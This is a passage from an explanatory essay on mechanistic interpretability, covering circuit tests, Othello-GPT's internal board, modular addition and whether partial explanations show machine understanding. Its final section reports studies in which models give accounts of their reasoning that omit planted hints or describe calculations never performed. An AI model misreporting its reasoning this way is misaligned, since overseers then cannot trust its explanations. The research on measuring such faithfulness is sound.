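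An exact match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way inside. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of both models in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer after that.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement by the method's developers, and it is a share of prompts rather than of mechanisms. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

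### Coverage in 2026

More recent work has applied the circuit tests to larger models. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn a labelling rule from examples in a prompt. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has about 30 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

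By their account, the model stores at each label's position what kind of sentence came before that label. Attention heads they call readers then find the labels whose stored kind matches the new sentence and copy them. Other heads, called brakes, make the model less likely to output whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao kept 79 of the model's 1,152 attention heads and replaced the output of the others. They report that these 79 heads preserved about 60% of the full model's lead for the right label over the wrong one. Their figures for one version of the test give 59% when the labels were rare words and 49% when they were symbols. A random set of about the same number of heads preserved almost none of the lead.

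The result depended heavily on the replacement values. With averages from ordinary text instead of similar prompts, an earlier version of the circuit did no better than random heads or no heads at all. The test also replaced heads only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. Processing earlier in the prompt, including the storing of information at the labels, ran as normal. The 60% therefore applies to how the model reads its stored information and doesn't measure how much of the storing Gao and Gao have explained.

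Adding another 110 heads made the circuit outperform the whole model, which shows that the circuit was still incomplete. The heads it left out had, on balance, been lowering the model's confidence in the answer, so an explanation that omits them can't account for how confident the model actually is. Scores over 100% aren't rare. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit's logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's.

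Their results also suggest that the mechanism doesn't depend on just a few essential parts. Switching off 20 readers together did serious damage, but no single reader mattered much. An explanation naming three or four heads would be easier to remember, but here it would leave out most of the mechanism.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. The circuits they found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. This resembles Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with readable models. It also has a similar limitation, because a small circuit in a specially trained network doesn't explain the networks people already use.

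### When several circuits pass

A high score is less informative if a rival explanation can match it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits within this network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 possible interpretations. For example, XOR could mean "at least one input is 1, but not both", or it could mean "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round". These give the same answers through different intermediate steps, and the neurons' activity was often consistent with more than one interpretation. Altogether there were more than 45,000 explanations, most of them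 incompatible with each other.

The numbers grew with the size of the network, and no network the researchers tested had exactly one interpreted circuit. But XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise they added, so there are few inputs on which a circuit could fail. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. A language model has vastly more tasks and inputs, which might rule out many rival explanations, but it also has vastly more parts in which such explanations could be found.

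Yavuz tested this in three small language models, using riddles with an intermediate step. One riddle about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", and the model must first work out that the main character is Simba. Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from the question "Who is the main character?" made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar". This worked for 28 of the 32 riddle-and-model pairs. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less sure of the right answer to begin with, perhaps because almost any intervention was then enough.

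If two groups can each produce an effect, a researcher who reports only one may be right that it is sufficient but wrong to call it *the* mechanism. When the model uses both groups, the mistake is an omission, and the completeness test should reveal it if the search is thorough enough. The case is harder when two explanations describe different steps and the tests favour neither. This may not matter, as Méloux and colleagues note, to someone who only wants to predict or control the model, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer.

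The choice of method can also determine which circuit researchers find. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, went back to GPT-2 small and the task with two names, and searched for circuits automatically with thousands of combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and Mahale summarised each circuit using a fixed rule based on its location in the network and its size. The summaries differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common summary placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

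Some of this disagreement was only about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only their location, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits were more consistent than random ones, so the methods find something real. But two competent analysts could give a regulator contradictory accounts of the same model without either making an obvious mistake.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

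Circuit tests use samples of inputs, while a compact proof uses an explanation of a model to guarantee that the model is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small networks that pick the largest number in a list.

Running such a network on every possible list proves exactly how accurate it is and requires no understanding, but this quickly becomes impractical. There are 16,777,216 possible lists of just four numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation can shorten the proof. If we know that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, we can verify those two facts from the weights and cover many lists at once.

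The proof has to allow for the largest effect that anything left out of the explanation could have. Suppose the mechanism we understand puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its rivals on every input, and three other parts of the network could each shift the result by up to 2 points. Their effects may cancel out in practice, but we can't prove it, so we have to allow for a total shift of 6, which is enough to overturn the answer. The proof then guarantees nothing. If we study one of these parts and show that it can shift the result by at most 0.5, the total falls to 4.5, which is less than the 5-point lead, and the guarantee holds for every input.

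A looser guarantee from a short proof is therefore a sign that the researchers have understood less of the mechanism. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and that more accurate understanding gave tighter guarantees. Length and tightness have to be judged together, because checking every input gives a perfectly tight guarantee without any understanding.

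The measure isn't perfect, because a guarantee can also be loose if the mathematics is clumsy. Small unexplained errors also add up in the worst case, as in the example with three parts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle to applying the method to larger models. A language model has so many partly understood components that a short proof of this kind would probably guarantee nothing useful.

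### What could be in the other 13%?

A score of 87% means that 87% of the performance remains on a set of test inputs, not that we understand 87% of the mechanism. The missing 13% could be a slight weakness on every input or complete failure on a few, like the first lender's applicants under 25.

The score can also change with the inputs. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found in GPT-2 using sentences with two people scored only 0.07 for faithfulness on sentences of that kind, and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

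Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design inputs that GPT-2 was likely to get wrong. Since the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. GPT-2 then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. They had found a real weakness using an incomplete explanation. But some heads also responded to the extra name in ways the original analysis didn't cover, which the researchers could not have discovered from any score on the original sentences.

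The unexplained part matters most when researchers are looking for something dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. A positive finding can be much stronger evidence. For example, when replacing Texas with California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, that is good evidence that the Texas step is real, even if most of the graph is unexplained.

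## Can a partial explanation show that a system has understood something?

A finding like the Texas step explains only a small part of what a language model does. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such findings can still show that the model understands some of what it writes about.

The opposing view is that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, is an extreme example of such a system. It seems to converse intelligently, but it only looks up its replies in an enormous table. If Blockhead understands nothing, then good answers don't prove understanding, and we have to look at how a system produces them.

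### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and look for a kind of internal organisation that could support each one.

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. It requires a feature, such as the one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
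- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of facts that change. It requires learned links between features, or an internal model of the changing situation.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. It requires a circuit that computes the rule instead of recalling stored examples.

Beckmann and Queloz compare a feature to a concept only if it meets several conditions. It must respond to the bridge in many forms, and its strongest responses must be to that bridge alone, because otherwise it might be a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It must also affect what the model does.

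They conclude that language models can understand in these ways, not that they usually do. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms, ranging from memorised passages to general algorithms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others determine that it ends in 5 and, more precisely, in 95.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a different test, which a system can pass to varying degrees. The system must contain a model of its subject that tracks the property in question without memorising examples. The parts of this model must have stable links to the things they stand for, and the system must be able to derive the property from the model. Freeborn uses compression, which Wilkenfeld used to define understanding, to distinguish tracking from memorising.

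If understanding comes in degrees, we need to know which standard someone is using to judge it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. We might say in a classroom that this child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun, but deny it in an astrophysics seminar. The child still understands something about the orbit, but not enough to meet the seminar's higher standard.

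### Existence and extent

Suppose someone tells a company that a model understands tax law. This combines two claims.

- **Existence:** the model contains a mechanism that tracks the structure of tax law, and it uses this mechanism.
- **Extent:** this mechanism, and no shortcut, produces the model's answers across the range of cases that matter.

A partial explanation can establish the first claim. If researchers find a mechanism and show that changing it changes the model's answers in the way expected under tax law, then the mechanism exists and the answers depend on it. Later discoveries elsewhere in the network might change how researchers describe the mechanism, but it would still exist. The main risk is that an intervention puts the network into a state it never otherwise enters, so researchers also need evidence from ordinary inputs.

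The second claim is much harder to establish because it covers inputs nobody has tried and parts of the network nobody has explained. Even if an explanation shows that one mechanism is present, the part of the network it leaves out might contain a shortcut that produces most of the answers.

The company probably cares more about the second claim, because it wants to know whether the model will handle an unusual tax return correctly. A model that has a good mechanism won't necessarily use it.

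Two mechanisms can also produce the same answer at the same time. Switching one off may then change very little, as with GPT-2's backup heads, so that test alone can't show which one the network normally uses.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known evidence for an internal model of a changing situation comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

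Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, with no board or rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular move, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

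They then looked for the board inside the network using probes, which are small separate models trained to read some property from a network's activity. These probes were trained to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Slightly more complicated probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

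A complicated probe might compute the state of the board on its own from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also tested the probes on an untrained network, where the complicated ones were wrong at least 25% of the time. Training had therefore made the state of the board much easier to read from the network's activity.

This still doesn't show that the network uses its encoding of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a single-layer network encodes the board, but that only deeper networks use that encoding to make predictions.

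To test whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activity partway through a calculation so that the probe would read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, but left the list of moves unchanged. If the network relied on its internal board, it should predict the moves legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes against the altered board without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

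The intervention worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a legal game, where it cut the average number of mistakes from 2.59 to 0.06. If the network had only memorised which moves tend to follow others, it would have had no games with such boards to draw on.

The internal board is also simpler than it first seemed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity could also change a disc's recorded owner, which reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10.

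Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the layout of the board, with similar internal features. It is therefore about as well established as any claim in this field that these networks can track a board they have never seen, and that at least Othello-GPT uses it to choose moves.

### What the board does not explain

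Nanda and colleagues found that in Othello-GPT, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. If the model always worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the board should appear first. The reversed order starts at about move 30, halfway through the game, and becomes more common as the game goes on. It also occurred when they checked only the squares that make each move legal.

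They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move. A network could then do well just by checking whether an empty square has the right kind of neighbours.

Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that language models may switch between modelling the world and relying on shallow heuristics, but the evidence better fits a network that does both at once. When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board after move 30, the network still followed the edited version, with an average of 0.112 mistakes compared with 1.988 without the edit. So the internal board was still affecting its choices, probably alongside simpler rules. But this average covers the whole second half of the game, so the network could have relied more on the simpler rules in the last few moves without the average showing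 it.

Another question is how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board using small decision trees. In one important layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a specific pattern, such as a diagonal line of discs that makes a particular square a legal move.

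To check this, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. However, the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability with those neurons off, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

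A person who understands Othello knows one rule about trapping discs and can apply it anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT seems to have a large collection of local rules instead. Under one rule that Singh and colleagues describe, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule ignores who owned the discs before, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to compensate.

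So there is strong evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board, but only weak evidence that it has grasped the principle behind the game. The network's design may be part of the reason, because its eight layers are too few to replay a 60-move game one move at a time, as a person would.

### Addition on a circle

The best evidence of principled understanding comes from an even smaller network, which learned modular addition. This is like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a clock with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113.

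At first, the network memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Each step is 360/113 degrees, so 55 becomes about 175.2° and 71 becomes about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

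cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c matches the combined angle:

score = cos(k × 360° × (a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much. A larger k separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some answers further away. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles. The table shows how this works for 55 + 71 with two circles, chosen for illustration.

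| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.91 |
| 78 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

Two circles almost rule out 14 and 78, but 16 still comes close to the right answer. The real network used five circles.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues tested this account by switching off either the proposed circuit or everything else at different stages of training. The circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised examples. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as training removed the memorised material. In the finished network, the formula with five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

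The extent claim is much easier to check here than in Othello because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can run the network on all of them. They can also run the proposed circuit alone on every sum to see whether the unexplained 5% ever changes an answer.

The range is small, though. Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network and also found strong evidence of a compact rule, but warns that nothing suggests a general grasp of arithmetic. The network cannot even represent the number 200. Freeborn adds that the result depends on weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights and so favours simple solutions; without it, the network keeps memorising.

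### Another way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues later found that small changes to a network's settings could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same sums, or several algorithms at once.

The method described above is called the clock. In the other main method, the pizza, the network finds the halfway point on the straight line between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 55 and 71, this point lies in the direction of 200.7°. Doubling that gives 401.4°, which again leads to 13. Unlike the clock, the pizza works poorly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, like 0 and 56, because the halfway point is then too close to the centre to have a clear direction. The network then has to rely on its other circles.

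Both kinds of network can get every sum right, so you can't tell from their accuracy which method they use. Someone who explains one network and assumes that another works the same way could easily be wrong. But both methods use the circular structure of the problem, so on Beckmann and Queloz's account, both networks have a good claim to principled understanding.

How different the methods are depends on the level of detail in which they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that networks that seem to use different methods carry out the same more abstract algorithm.

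### Is it easier to show that understanding is missing?

Finding one shortcut might seem enough to show that a system doesn't understand something. The classic example is the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, which introduced LIME. They made the classifier bad on purpose by training it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies were in snow.

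Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled images as wolves or huskies. It got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. The classifier in the study had learned to recognise pictures of horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data had a tag in the corner naming their source, and heat maps showed that the classifier relied on the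 tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

But when Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heat maps into groups, they found that the classifier relied on the tag for only some pictures. For others, it relied on the horse and rider, or on things like wooden hurdles. Someone who had looked only at the pictures with tags might have concluded that the classifier had learned nothing about what horses look like.

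A shortcut therefore counts against the extent claim but not necessarily against the existence claim. To show that a system doesn't understand horses at all, we would have to show that it contains no adequate mechanism, and a partial explanation can't do that. Failing to find a mechanism is also weak evidence that there isn't one. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT failed to recover the board state because they were trained to classify pieces as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours".

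Wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a correct mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument if it has absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions."

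It is easier to show that a system fails a particular standard over a particular range than to show that it has understood something. If a classifier labels a tagged picture of a car as a horse, it can't reliably recognise horses in tagged pictures, and no discovery about the rest of the network will change that.

Finding the shortcut is the hard part. Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow because they had planted it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied the case where people don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on various artefacts and checked whether three kinds of explanation would reveal them: feature attributions, measures of how much a model relies on a given concept, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

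None of them worked well when the user didn't already suspect the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. A heat map shows which part of an image matters but not which property of that part matters. If it highlights the background, a user may think of the scenery and never consider the blur. Attributions also pointed to artefacts that the model didn't use.

So an explanation that shows no shortcut is poor evidence that there isn't one, but seeing a shortcut is a good reason to run a further test, like pasting the tag onto the car.

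### What behaviour adds

That test didn't require understanding the classifier's internals. We can learn about a system from its behaviour even without an explanation, and recent results are mixed.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checkable proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about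 the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

Nobody has explained how the models found these proofs, but the models almost certainly contain mechanisms that track a great deal of mathematical structure. There was no earlier proof to memorise, and a shortcut that merely makes an argument look right would not get past a program that checks every step.

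The proofs also bear on a distinction that Beckmann and Queloz borrow from psychology. Crystallised understanding is what a model acquires in training, like the circuit for modular addition. Fluid understanding is the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem, and they report that language models tend to find this harder. A proof of a famous open problem probably requires some fluid understanding, but we can't tell how much. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but Alpöge had guided the approach until then. A system that tries huge numbers of steps and keeps the ones that work may also need less understanding for each step.

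The proofs reveal little about how much a system understands. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

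The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models use shortcuts. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each question right and its mistakes were independent, it would answer five in a row correctly 86% of the time. A small chance of error on every question could therefore produce the same drop as a shortcut that works reliably on most questions but fails on a few. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the mistakes cluster around particular questions or variants. A model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it would be another example of uneven understanding.

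Behaviour is also less informative within a familiar range. Freeborn trained two systems on observations of Mars by the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. One fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky. The other fitted an elliptical orbit around the Sun and calculated the position from that. Both had some success in predicting where Mars would appear, but only the second contained an estimate of the orbit's eccentricity, or how stretched it is. Its estimate was 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, though Freeborn had given it an advantage by building in the assumption of an elliptical orbit. Someone who saw only the predictions for familiar dates might not have realised that the two systems represented the planet's motion so differently.

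### Jet streams without understanding

Some objections would remain even if researchers had explained every part of a network. One, which Beckmann and Queloz credit to an anonymous reviewer, compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, the fast, narrow winds high in the atmosphere, but they still emerge from its calculations, and a suitable probe could find them. Nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams, so why say that Othello-GPT understands the board?

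Beckmann and Queloz give three replies.

1. Linear probes can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple and orderly way.
2. The patterns for neighbouring squares are similar to each other, so the network's internal layout resembles the real board.
3. Editing the internal board changes the moves that the network predicts.

The second reply is tentative, as they acknowledge. They haven't shown that the network uses this layout, and Li and colleagues found a weaker version of it even with an untrained network.

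The other two don't clearly separate the cases. The strength of a jet stream might also be easy to read from a climate model, perhaps as an average of wind speeds, and changing those winds would change the model's weather too.

A better reply draws on a point Beckmann and Queloz make about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. On one philosophical theory, an internal state represents something if it has the function of doing so, and training can give it that function by keeping whatever improves the network's predictions. Othello-GPT's internal board survived training because it helped the network predict legal moves. On this theory, it therefore has the function of representing the board and can fail to do so correctly, as it does when the network loses track of a disc. The jet stream in a climate model is just a consequence of equations about air and doesn't have the function of representing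 a jet stream, although the whole simulation may represent the atmosphere.

This reply doesn't work for every claim of machine understanding. In another of Freeborn's experiments, a small network learned to describe the surface of a ring doughnut from the values of a formula at many separate points. The surface it learned had exactly one hole, although the training data included no explicit description of holes. Freeborn counts this as a form of understanding that the doughnut has one hole. But the network only produced the surface, and a separate program counted the hole. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one place, but elsewhere describes a key step of it as the human investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, this case is much like the jet stream example.

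### Can any mechanism grasp meaning?

Other sceptics think no mechanism could be enough. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) distinguish processing signs according to rules from understanding what the signs mean, which they say requires intuition. They argue that if meaning can't be reduced to rules, a machine can't understand. They add that the rules are enough to explain what machines do, without crediting them with understanding. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1980, imagining a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language.

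The first argument depends on whether meaning can be reduced to rules, which the two sides dispute. The second argument may rule out understanding in people too. A complete account of a person's neurons might explain everything the person does without using the word "understanding", but few people would conclude that the person understands nothing. Sceptics can answer that we know from our own experience that people understand, but have no such evidence about machines.

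More detailed explanations won't resolve this disagreement, because they would only describe more of the mechanism. Freeborn avoids it by proposing a deliberately thin notion of understanding, which makes no claim about experience or the ordinary meaning of the word. A sceptic like Garrido-Merchán or Blanco could accept every experiment on Othello-GPT, including the finding that it tracks the board, and still refuse to call this understanding.

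## What does a system's own account of its reasoning leave out?

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, or read the chain of thought it wrote before answering. Either account is much easier to follow than a circuit of 79 attention heads. But the same network produces both the answer and the account, and the account can be wrong even when the answer is right.

### Claude's account of its own addition

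Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One produces a rough estimate, 92, and the other gets the last digit, 5, from a memorised table of one-digit sums. Together they determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

After tracing these paths with attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before.

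The model's account is partly right, because looking up 6 + 9 is also the first step of the schoolbook method. But it describes carrying a digit, and the graph shows an estimate instead. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so the model might have a carrying mechanism that the graph misses, but the paths in the graph can produce the answer without one.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to add separately, through whatever changes to its weights improved its answers. Many people have written about carrying the 1, but hardly anyone describes estimating a sum while looking up its last digit.

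The model produced this account after it had answered, so the account can't have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes its earlier words as input as it continues, so the written steps can be part of the calculation.

The steps a model writes out sometimes match its internal computation and sometimes don't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where the model's written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one.

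*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sometimes worked backwards when given a hint about the final answer. In one case, the hinted answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine.

### Many paths, one line of text

A language model runs its whole network once for each word or part of a word it writes. Thousands of components work at the same time during each run. A chain of thought consists only of the words produced, so it doesn't show what else the network computed.

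Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for √144. It might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for finding square roots and match the question to similar ones in its training data, all at once. Its written reasoning usually gives only one of these routes. They describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning and the model still answered 12. The step was true and may have described one of the routes, but the answer didn't depend on the model writing it down.

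Much of the evidence for parallel routes comes from small models, though Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones. The mismatch explains why a written account can't list everything that affected an answer, but not why it would omit an important influence that takes one sentence to state.

### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the model's account of its reasoning includes it. Young (2026) ran this test in four steps in *Lie to Me*.

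1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of changed answers for which the text acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 100 answers and the text acknowledges it in 40 of those cases, the score is 40%.

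Young adapted the test from Yanda Chen and colleagues, who used it in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions. Overall, they acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

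DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its score rose from 39% to 74.8%. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model itself may have changed, so these figures don't show that models became more open within a year. Within Young's study, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher than the older ones from the same companies, while model size made little difference.

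The results varied greatly with the kind of hint and with how Young decided what counted as an acknowledgement. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed any text without them to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by words and panel |
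|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By one method, the professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint, and by the other it is the most acknowledged. A model might write that the professor favours C, say it will check, and then argue for C on other grounds. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge deciding whether the argument depends on the professor may not. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a figure for the word search alone, which finds acknowledgements in 74.4% of the same 10,276 cases, compared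 with 69.7% for Claude and 82.6% for the combined method.

Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. A model for which B and C are nearly tied might change its answer on a second try even without a hint, in which case there is no influence to acknowledge. This is probably rare, because Young chose settings that make answers as repeatable as possible. It would matter most for the hint about an earlier answer, which changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen answer key.

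Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough word count, the chains of thought mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answers about 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because models keep their final answers short.

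### Incomplete or unfaithful?

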